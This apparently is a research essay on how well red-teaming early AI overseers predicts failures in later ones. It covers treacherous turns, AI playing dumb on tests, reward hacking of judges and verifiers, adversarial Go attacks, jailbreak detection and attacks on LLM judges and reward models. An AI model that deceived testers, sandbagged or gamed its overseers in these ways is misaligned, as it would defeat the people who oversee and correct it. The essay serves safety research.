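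Having more options can do damage even when none of them is a new kind of option. Picking the option with the highest score tends to mean picking one that the score overrates, an effect Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the overseer's score for each is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the overseer overrates its top choice by 0.85 points if there are 3 options, by 2.5 points if there are 100, and by 3.2 points if there are 1,000. A red team could predict this growth from the weak overseer, because it depends only on the size and spread of the overseer's errors. But the team would learn nothing about the overseer's errors on made-up reports by measuring its errors on honest ones.

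### The safety test objection

John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, gave the name "safety test objection" to an obvious reply to predictions of AI catastrophe. The objection is that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment, which should ensure that it is friendly before they release it. Bostrom had already replied that an unfriendly AI would also behave well in the tests, because doing so would get it released.

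Yudkowsky makes the same reply with the example of a con man. Suppose that on Wednesday someone is due to give you a billion dollars, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking the person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't help, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an altruist. The evidence is about equally probable whether or not the person is a con man, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1:1. If the chance that the person was a con man was 10 percent before Tuesday, it is still 10 percent after ten bills, or a thousand. If a con man would hand over each bill only half the time, ten bills would cut the chance to about 0.01 percent. Repeated tests are persuasive only when each one has some chance of catching a bad system. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* has a similar parable about an investment fraud, in which the fraudster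 pays early investors to attract new ones.

The 1:1 ratio applies to passed tests. A failed test is usually definite evidence of a flaw, because a system hiding its flaws has no reason to display one. An exception is what Danaher calls playing dumb, where an AI deliberately fails hard tests to hide how capable it is. A red team should therefore trust the failures it finds more than a clean record, but be more careful about a failure that makes the system look harmless.

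In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher argues that accepting this reply has "profound epistemic costs", since it seems that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. He compares Bostrom with theists who answer the problem of evil by saying that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Both argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem, because a mind much greater than ours may be involved. Danaher adds that if an AI can play dumb, a dangerous one may already exist, perhaps in a self-driving car.

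Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd as it stands. It resembles Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but rightly ignored in daily life. On this view, developers should keep testing cautiously, as they have done with some success. The second is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, so people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't firmly choose between them, but he notes one reason to favour the second. A theist's God made everything we observe, so all of it is some evidence about God's intentions, whereas people would know an AI only from its behaviour in an artificial test.

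Yudkowsky answers that expecting a con man to have a warm handshake takes no strained reasoning, unlike explaining malaria as the work of a benevolent God. He also rules out less evidence than Danaher fears. He suggests that developers could monitor an AI's thoughts and record them permanently, to catch its first intention to hide anything before it can hide that intention. This is a fair reply in principle because it names evidence that would count. But in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about getting such evidence. He writes that nobody knows what goes on inside current models, and that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Danaher's complaint still has some force as long as nobody can read a model's thoughts reliably.

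### Overseers that can and cannot pretend

A reward model with frozen weights gives the same input the same score whether the input comes from a red team or from a policy in training, and it does not act strategically to pass tests. The same is true of a program that checks an agent's work. Passing a test is therefore ordinary evidence that such an overseer will perform well later, and the only doubt is whether later inputs will resemble the tested ones. The policy trained against a fixed overseer may still act strategically.

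In an amplified overseer made of capable models, a copy that reads a suspicious log line might work out that a tester planted it, and grade that line with unusual care. Researchers have already recorded models behaving differently when they believe they are being tested. Such behavior is a treacherous turn only if the model also has a goal that passing the test would help it achieve. In iterated amplification, if X had a reason to hide its flaws as the model being trained, it would have the same reason when helping the overseer.

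If the successor pretends, both ratios for scoring predictions become unreliable. Attacks saved from the early overseer might fail on the successor only because it recognises them, which would make the carry-over rate look low. The second team would also find fewer of the successor's failures, and would estimate coverage from only those the successor didn't hide.

When more options are the only problem, a red team is better placed than the programmers in the fable, who had to wait until the AI thought of heroin. The team can write the made-up security report by hand and submit it to the overseer long before any policy is able to write one. The overseer's mistake doesn't depend on who wrote the report, so the team may find a flaw that developers would miss if they only watched the policy train. Dai's objection still applies, since the team can submit only what it can think of and construct.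 Yudkowsky expects this limit to matter a great deal, because a powerful AI searches among options that people never consider.

A new option also doesn't necessarily bring a new class of failure. The made-up report is an unsupported claim to have checked something, and a red team might well have listed that class after attacking the first overseer. Failures of that class would then count towards coverage, which drops only if later options exploit flaws with different causes. Yudkowsky believes that many of them will, but the barrel example shows only that early tests cannot rule this out.

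### How sudden the change will be

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, that many alignment problems won't appear naturally until a system is already dangerous. Lacking better information, he guesses that about half of the problems of a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than people) would appear only after the problem of it deceiving its programmers. Developers could try to cause the later problems early, in weak systems. They would have to forecast all of the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work in a much stronger system, which he thinks is "possibly kinda hard".

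He also expects fast gains in capability to bring many of the problems at once. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for a long time their behaviour served that end. Then, late in their history and quickly by evolution's standards, people developed contraception and began to reflect on what they wanted.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a failure would be irreversible. But he thinks they can learn from experiments before then, and accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn beforehand. *AGI Ruin* also says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so the two men disagree mainly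 about how useful that information is.

Christiano thinks it will be worth a lot because he expects AI to change gradually. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a system to leap from low to high intelligence without training in between. Developers will keep training the system as its intelligence rises, and can correct it as they go. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection because people can deliberately shape the training. He thinks a programme to breed humans for friendliness, run carefully by the friendliest and smartest of those it produced, might plausibly work until the humans it produced were far more capable than people are now.

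Christiano also responds to the concern that an AI might hide its abilities. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. Before an AI can design advanced nanotechnology, another will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument against hidden ability but a much weaker one against hidden aims, because an AI can do excellent work and still intend to misuse its position later. Christiano acknowledges that, at some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training to preserve their influence.

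He argues that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, later problems won't affect the outcome, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. A commenter on the post adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. It remains an open question whether clumsy early attempts resemble skilled later ones.

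Christiano concedes that he doubts any reward function exists that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as it can. He is most hopeful about a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the AI in training, which is what an amplified overseer is supposed to provide. In the log-file example, an improved overseer might compare each report with a record of which files the model had opened, and give the made-up report no points. The overseer needs to learn to do this before the policy learns to make things up. A red team that submits a made-up report early gives the developers more time to improve the overseer.

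Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2021, doubts that useful systems need the abilities that make AI so dangerous. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the fact that AI has met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, summarizes the debate in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), with corrections from both sides. According to his summary, Ngo thinks people might use AI for alignment research without building a system that makes long-term plans in the real world, or might build one that only proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out.

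Yudkowsky answers that an AI powerful enough to do research that matters is dangerous because of that power, however narrow the system is. He compares asking for a safely weak AI that does such work to asking for "nonwet water". A plan that the AI only proposes can be just as dangerous, he argues, if people carry it out without understanding it. If Ngo is right, developers could keep overseers narrow for longer, perhaps as graders of single steps, and would have less reason to fear that the overseers were pretending. Shah, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, says that he too expects gradual progress, with AI's shallow rules of thumb becoming steadily less shallow. He takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind when a system begins to plan by thinking through consequences.

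Even if overseers changed gradually, red-teaming the first would become less predictive with each successor, because small changes add up. Suppose that at each step a tenth of the overseer's failures, spread evenly over the existing classes, are replaced by failures of new classes. The classes found on the first overseer would cover 90 percent of its first successor's failures, but only 35 percent of its tenth successor's. A team that red-teamed every overseer could keep covering 90 percent of the next one's failures. But if a jump in capability brought five steps' worth of change between two tests, that team's coverage would fall to 59 percent.

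## The argument that repairs push failures elsewhere

Growing capability causes new failures, and repairs may too. When a red team finds a failure, developers usually block it, and the system may then fail in a similar way that nobody has blocked. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this is likely. Suppose an AI prefers option X to all others, and its programmers add a penalty that excludes X. The AI may then choose X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X attractive probably makes X′ attractive too.

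Arbital's example resembles the fable about making people smile. An AI has the goal of human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. It does harmless chores until it understands the world well enough to plan to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. A slightly smarter version turns to cocaine, so they penalise other prohibited drugs too. The AI then considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list. They penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans a separate machine to administer the heroin. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay people to do it, and when they rule that out, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty for persuasion, the AI goes back to its chores, but it keeps getting smarter until nobody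 can edit its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

Suppose an AI with goal U₁ chooses a harmful option X₁. The programmers add a penalty P₁, which gives a new goal U₂. U₂ leads to acceptable behaviour with the options the AI has then, so the repair seems to have worked. When the AI gains more options, its best choice under U₂ is X₂, which resembles X₁ but differs just enough to avoid P₁.

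According to Arbital, this pattern should appear under three conditions. The system must be searching for options that serve its goal, so that blocking one leads it to another. There must be too many options for people to list all those similar to the blocked one. In tic-tac-toe, they could check that no other square works like the centre. And people must lack an exact definition of a good outcome. Chess has one because the rules settle who has won, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of good play.

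Christiano commented that he agreed with the article's basic view, but took it as a reason not to build such systems. He thought that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and expected reasonable people to work on other designs. The article's author suspected that they really disagreed about "approval agents", which do what their overseer would approve of, and bet that these would also end up searching for the best-scoring option. In iterated amplification, X would search this way only if it trained on the overseer's scores instead of imitating its answers.

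### Correcting an overseer one error at a time

The overseer that gives one point for every log in a security report is an example. In the invented figures below, its developers repair it three times. The first repair removes the points for logs the model never opened. The second requires a quotation from beyond the log's first line, and the third requires quotations from two different parts of the log.

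| What the model does | Real value | Original score | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens no logs and describes 100 | −30 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens 97, reads the first line of each and invents the rest | −28 | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies one later line from each of 93 and invents the rest | −25 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Reads and describes 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

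A model that always picks the highest-scoring option drops its current trick after each repair. The first two repairs raise the real value of its report only from −30 to −25. The third raises it to 40, because no remaining trick scores more than honest work, which scores 80 points. The third repair works until the model learns a new trick that scores higher than that, such as copying two lines from each log. A developer could avoid this series of repairs by having the overseer check every statement in the report against the log it describes.

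The example is discouraging about repairs, but it suggests that early red-teaming can still predict later failures. None of the blocked tricks works on the repaired overseer, so the carry-over rate is zero. But all the tricks are unsupported claims to have checked something, so a red team that had named this class after finding the first one would have full coverage. If X′ is the option most like X, it will often share X's cause. Early red-teaming predicts less when a repair blocks the whole class and the model switches to another. For instance, if the overseer counts files, the model might split one log into ten files and describe each honestly. Training runs with one flaw blocked, like those of Lyu and colleagues, can show how far a policy moves.

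### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a system might infer a general rule from enough examples. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and so on through many colours. The robot could infer from these bans that it shouldn't break any vase, rather than taking each ban literally. Even the first ban requires some generalising, since the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light.

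Armstrong hoped that a varied set of patches might teach a system restrictions that look like none of the examples. He wasn't sure any set would be rich enough, and he thought the system might learn to manipulate the people issuing the bans. One commenter was more hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple, smooth rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". A reply pointed out that the simplest rule that fits the examples can be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example and is simpler than any account of what they want. The same could happen with the security reports. The three tricks scored 100, 97 and 93, so an overseer could learn from them that any report describing more than 90 logs is bad. It would then reject an honest model that had learned to read 95.

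Another commenter offered a real case, in which the patch was a change to a game's rules. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. Each fleet had to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. From 1982 the organisers slowed these exchanges. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. This is worse than Arbital's argument requires, because the repair itself created some of the loopholes.

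The argument would fail for any repair that removed a whole class of failures. To show that a repair did this, red-teamers have to attack the repaired system again, with freedom to adapt and at least as much effort as it took to find the original failure, and find no more failures with the same cause. Replaying the old attack can't show that the whole class is gone.

### A judge that one general check protected

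A repair by researchers at Meta may have met this standard. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks for AI agents in a simulated smartphone, with a verifier that compares what the agent did with a reference solution. The verifier requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the content of a message, it uses a language model to check whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

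The researchers trained an agent with the verifier's verdict as its reward. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user one answer, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex strings of code. One such message contained no meaningful information, but the code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the answer. The researchers then added the same check on answer style to every task. In follow-up experiments, this check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

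The repair probably worked because it was much broader than the exploit. An answer to "Which city do most of my friends live in?" doesn't need to contain code, so the check could exclude every variety of code string with little effect on honest answers. Arbital similarly recommends defining what a system may do instead of listing what it may not. The case also closely resembles part of an amplified overseer, since a judge was grading a policy that trained against it.

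But the evidence is thin. Froger and colleagues give no figures for the repair, and continued training tests a verifier only against the exploits that agent happened to try. They also compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels for 450 attempts at the tasks. The verifier agreed with the humans 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a language model that judged everything by itself. But those attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle a policy that learns to fool it during training.

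### Go programs that kept losing to the same idea

Researchers have attacked repaired Go programs much harder. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games used a "cyclic" attack. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is and loses it. An earlier attack exploited the way KataGo passes its turn, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes that attack as easier to defend against than the cyclic one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the cyclic attack succeeded against a version of KataGo that was already immune to the passing attack. So the repair did stop one class of failure, and the attackers found another.

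The cyclic class proved much harder to close. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions since December 2022. At first this was 0.08 percent of games, and later a few tenths of a percent.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
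- They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type.

Newly trained adversaries then attacked each defence. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it searches about 64 or more positions per move.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Gift |
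| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Cyclic |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Cyclic |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

The defences stopped the attacks they were trained on. KataGo's official networks never lost to the original adversary, and after nine rounds the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already played. The defences also made attacks require more computation. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Training that adversary still took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program.

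Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic. They differed in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, but Tseng and colleagues say that a person would find these differences subtle and each attack about equally easy to defend against. KataGo trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still didn't learn what they had in common, which counts against Armstrong's hope. An amateur can learn the rule from a short explanation. In Gaia2, people wrote the general rule themselves instead of relying on the judge to infer it from examples, which may be why one repair was enough.

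The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It expects to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network.

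Someone who knew only the cyclic class in 2022 could therefore have predicted the cause of most later defeats, though not the positions. This somewhat overstates how predictable the defeats were, because most of the new adversaries started as copies of an older cyclic one. Two started from an early version that didn't yet use cyclic attacks; one rediscovered the cyclic attack and the other found the gift attack.

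The vision transformer is the closest thing in these experiments to a successor without repairs. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied KataGo's mistakes. The original adversary won just 2.5 percent of its games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move, but a retrained adversary won 78 percent even when the transformer searched 65,536. The same class of attack therefore still worked on a different architecture, though the original attack rarely did. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training, which KataGo also used, causes the weakness.

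These results describe networks up to May 2024. In the peer-reviewed version of April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of the three defences withstands an attacker who adapts, but they did not conclude that a defence is impossible. Any fixed attack was easy to defend against, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a defence that holds. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from.

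In later work outside Go, repairs carried over to some new attacks better than others. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a chat model trained against an attacker that kept changing. The defence focused on attacks written in readable language. Among established attacks of that kind, PAIR's success rate on harmful test requests fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent, and TAP's fell from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. GCG, which adds optimised strings of characters to a request, still succeeded on 25.3 percent, down from 61.6 percent.

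*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a literal case of the nearest unblocked strategy. Attacking and defending agents took turns revising their programs for a simulated humanoid robot. The defender limited how fast the robot's reported progress and rotation could change, and later attacks falsified these readings but kept the changes just below the limits. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs with attacks that would have stopped an undefended robot.

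### Jailbreaks that drifted for ten months

In all these experiments, somebody was deliberately looking for a way around the latest repair. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that changed without anyone targeting the overseer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to do what its safety training forbids. Their overseer was a detector, a small language model that flags jailbreaks before the chat model answers.

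The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. One template after another became popular as companies trained their chat models to resist known jailbreaks and users looked for new ones. Half the sampling favoured templates with many votes, as a novice would, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The drift in the data therefore partly reflects real changes and partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about how people choose templates.

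A detector trained only on the first month's data got gradually worse. When it was set to flag only one harmless prompt in a thousand, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months, and it caught 95.8 percent over the whole period. At the same setting, retraining every week raised the overall figure to 99.7 percent. This worked equally well whether people labelled the new prompts or the detector trained on its own verdicts.

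A detector that learns from its own verdicts is a small version of an overseer that helps form its successor. When people labelled only the first week of data, a detector that retrained itself every two months caught 96.3 percent of jailbreaks, at a setting that flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred. One that never retrained caught 98.0 percent, so the errors in the first detector's own labels apparently outweighed the benefit of new data. With human labels, retraining every two months raised the catch rate to 99.7 percent.

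A first-month detector still caught 94.5 percent of jailbreaks in the last month, which suggests that most of the later ones closely resembled earlier ones. But Piet and colleagues also tried two completely different automated methods that don't appear in the data, GCG and AutoDAN. The regularly retrained detector caught 14 and 10 percent, respectively, of the attacks that produced harmful answers.

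A second detector, which tests a suspected jailbreak's effect rather than its wording, caught 79 and 51 percent of the same attacks. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the detector separates the jailbreak from the request, attaches ten other harmful requests to it, and checks whether the chat model answers them. It caught more of the unfamiliar attacks than the retrained detector, which had learned from examples of what attacks look like. On ordinary jailbreaks it was less accurate than the retrained detector, but its accuracy didn't decline over the ten months.

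The study assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. A policy trained against an overseer's scores constantly adapts to that overseer, so the slow drift of 2023 is probably a best case.

### Testing a repair on variants

Developers can find out how general a repair is by testing it on attacks similar to the one that prompted it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, but haven't run it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. In their example, a developer retrains an AI assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and needs to know how much this helps. If the red team rarely finds jailbreaks, the developer will have few repairs to study. The developer therefore edits each jailbreak to make N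 variants and gives one to each of N red-team members, who continue as if they had found it themselves.

The same procedure would work for an overseer. Suppose a red team finds a made-up security report that the overseer accepts, then writes 20 variants, of which the overseer accepts 16. The developers repair the overseer after seeing only the original report, and it now accepts 4 of those 16. The repair has stopped 12 of the working variants, or 75 percent, so it covers more than the single example. The red team then gets a day to rework those 12, and 9 of them succeed again. Against people who adapt, the repair holds for only 3 of the 16, or 19 percent. This lower figure matters more for an overseer that a policy will train against. KataGo's repair would have looked perfect in a replay of the original attack, but a slightly modified attack then won 92 percent of games.

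The developers would need to repeat this for several discovered attacks, because sixteen variants of one report are not independent tests. The variants, like the findings withheld from the people doing the repairs, must stay out of the overseer's training data.

Testing variants of a known attack can't reveal a failure that has moved to another class. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a broader measure for software, residual vulnerabilities, which tests whether any other exploit succeeds after a repair stops the original one. In one experiment, AI agents attack and defend the same software over 576 rounds, and the attacker can read the defender's patch. A repair counts as a win for the defender only if the software is secure and still works. Repairs to overseers need the same condition. An overseer that rejected every report would stop all the variants, so developers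 must also check that the repaired overseer still accepts honest reports.

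## Which weaknesses persist in judges and reward models as they grow

Developers fine-tune judges, switch to newer models and train larger ones, usually to improve accuracy rather than to fix a particular weakness. The resulting versions of judges and reward models resemble an early overseer and its successor more closely than Go programs do, because they score other models' outputs. However, they don't include the person who splits up the question in iterated amplification.

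### A judge and its base model

The most direct example is R1-Distill-Verifier, which Lyu and colleagues found more accurate than its base model but easier to fool. A lone opening brace fooled it on 63 percent of 471 problems, up from 13 percent for the base model, and the phrase "Thought process:" fooled it on 61 percent, up from 37 percent.

A red team that had found both attacks on the base model would have seen that the model accepts text containing no answer, a type of failure that persisted in the verifier. But the team would probably have reported the phrase as the main problem, because the base model accepted it almost three times as often as the brace. The verifier, however, accepted the brace slightly more often than the phrase.

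Fine-tuning may not explain the whole increase, because the two judges had different prompts. The verifier's prompt includes the maths question and asks for a step-by-step explanation. The base model's prompt leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The lack of such a warning may be part of the reason the verifier accepts a lone brace so often. Because the audit used only one prompt per judge, it cannot separate the effects of the prompt and the training.

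### The same judge with a different prompt

A prompt alone can change a judge's behaviour by at least as much. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge compared a reference translation with a deliberately poor one that contained an attack. The table gives results for "fake completion", a class of attack that makes it look as if the judge has already finished its task. An attack succeeded if the judge did not choose the reference translation.

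| Judge | Vanilla prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

No judge was the most robust under every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attack completely with the Arena-Hard prompt but failed in 73 percent of comparisons with the Google Vertex prompt. Changing the prompt can also make a judge more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Switching Mistral-7B from the vanilla prompt to Arena-Hard raised the success rate of fake-completion attacks from 37.5 to 96.3 percent but cut that of fake-reasoning attacks from 40.8 to 1.7 percent. These rates include some ordinary mistakes, since a judge can prefer a poor translation without being fooled by the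 attack.

Li and colleagues made the optimised prompt by starting from Arena-Hard and replacing one component at a time, testing each change with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge and fake completion as the attack. They report that the optimised prompt consistently outperforms existing prompts. It helped Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B a great deal, but OpenChat-3.5, the judge they tuned it on, resisted fake completion better with Arena-Hard.

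A red team's finding therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt. This is a problem for red-teaming amplified overseers, because the person keeps writing new subquestions and each copy of the model gets different wording. The team would need to test each attack under many wordings before it could say much about a successor, even one built from the same model.

### Newer judges with the same prompt

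Lyu and colleagues gave the same prompt to several judges, including three Qwen models. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, dates from 2024, and the other two date from 2026.

| Judge | Accepts a lone brace | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

Someone who had attacked Qwen2.5-7B would have been right to warn about the brace in Qwen3.6, which accepts it even more often, but their warning about the phrase would have been nearly useless. Neither warning would have helped much with Qwen3.8, which accepted only the phrase and, on 0.4 percent of problems, the word "True". Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against Qwen3.8 because none of the known flaws was common enough for the policy to exploit.

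Size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.8 has fewer total parameters than Qwen3.6, and xVerify, a much smaller judge with half a billion parameters, accepts each audited string on at most 0.4 percent of problems. The differences may come from training, but the audit doesn't show which part.

These results roughly measure how often known weaknesses carry over to other judges, but they provide almost no evidence about how many of a judge's weaknesses belong to known families. Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their 14 families of bad answers from one earlier study of maths verifiers and the last from another, then tested one string from each. Qwen3.8 resisted all 14 strings, which came from families that had worked on other judges. Nobody searched for new strings that it would accept, so its weaknesses could belong to the old families, to new ones, or to both.

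### Larger and smaller judges

Comparing judges from the same family comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Li and colleagues tested ten judges with seven attacks, this time asking each judge to score a single low-quality answer. The attacks succeeded 76.7 percent of the time on average against the 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging, and 62.3 percent against the 13-billion-parameter version. They also inflated the larger version's scores by less, an average of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale compared with 2.5. But the averages hide wide variation between attacks. Against the larger version, one attack still succeeded 95.8 percent of the time and another only 26.7 percent.

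Larger judges have no advantage in comparisons between model families. Attacks succeeded 92.1 percent of the time on gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, and inflated its scores by the equivalent of 2.6 points. One attack, an instruction to disregard earlier context, succeeded 99.7 percent of the time and raised scores by 8.6 points. Attacks succeeded about 75.5 percent of the time on both the group of general-purpose models and the group fine-tuned for judging, but they raised the fine-tuned group's scores twice as much.

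Attacks succeeded more often on OpenAI's GPT-5 (82.8 percent) than on its predecessor GPT-4o (71.3 percent), though they raised GPT-5's scores by only 1.2 points on average. GPT-5 was no better on that measure either, since GPT-4o had the smallest average rise of all ten judges. The success rates probably overstate how often an attack would change a decision, because an attack counts as successful if the judge's score rises even slightly more than the answer's measured quality does. An attack also counts if it makes the answer a little worse and the score stays the same.

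Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-3 as judges under four attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. On average, attacks succeeded 65.9 percent of the time on the smaller judge and 61.6 percent on the larger one. But the smaller judge changed its verdict only 30 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the larger one. A red team could therefore find the larger judge slightly safer or considerably more dangerous, depending on which measure it used.

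*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports the same success rates for the same judges as the earlier paper, so it is not a second experiment, but it corrects the error bars. For the larger Gemma judge under the simplest attack, the 95 percent interval widens from about ±4 percentage points to about ±7. The earlier paper describes smaller models as more vulnerable, while the thesis concludes from the same numbers that the Gemma family is highly vulnerable regardless of size. The thesis's reading is safer because the most effective attack succeeded 73.8 percent of the time on the small judge and 72.3 percent on the large one, a difference well within the error.

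Alibaba Cloud offers its commercial judge, PAI-Judge, in an ordinary and a "Plus" version, and Li and colleagues tried to raise the score of a single flawed answer on both. Standard attacks made little difference, but adding long, irrelevant text to an optimised version of the answer changed both judges' scores substantially. As the text grew, the ordinary version's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10. The overall score on Plus dropped to about 1 at two lengths and reached about 8 at 2,000 characters, as it did on the ordinary version. Both versions were sensitive to irrelevant text, but the most effective lengths on one could not be relied on for the other. Because only one answer was tested, this result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

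### Three sizes of a reward model

Reward models offer a cleaner comparison of sizes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three are Llama models trained further on 26 million human and AI preference comparisons. As far as the researchers know, nobody had trained them to resist attacks.

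One attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up. Its success rate increased with model size, and was highest against the 8-billion-parameter model. The other attacks edit a bad answer step by step until it outscores a good one. The 3-billion model was generally the most robust to these attacks, which either needed the most edits or succeeded least often against it. The trend from the 1-billion model to the 3-billion one therefore correctly predicted that the 8-billion model would be more vulnerable to inserted sentences. But a red team that had tested only the two smaller models could easily have wrongly expected the 8-billion model to be even harder to attack by editing.

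In the inserted-sentence test, any increase in the score counts as a success, even one too small to change which answer the reward model prefers. The editing attacks have to meet a much stricter standard, but they work nearly every time if the attacker can make enough edits, so the researchers counted edits as well as successes. Against their own 3-billion-parameter reward model, edits that resemble typing errors succeeded 93 percent of the time, and swaps of natural-looking words succeeded 99 percent of the time. Inserted sentences succeeded only 2.3 percent of the time.

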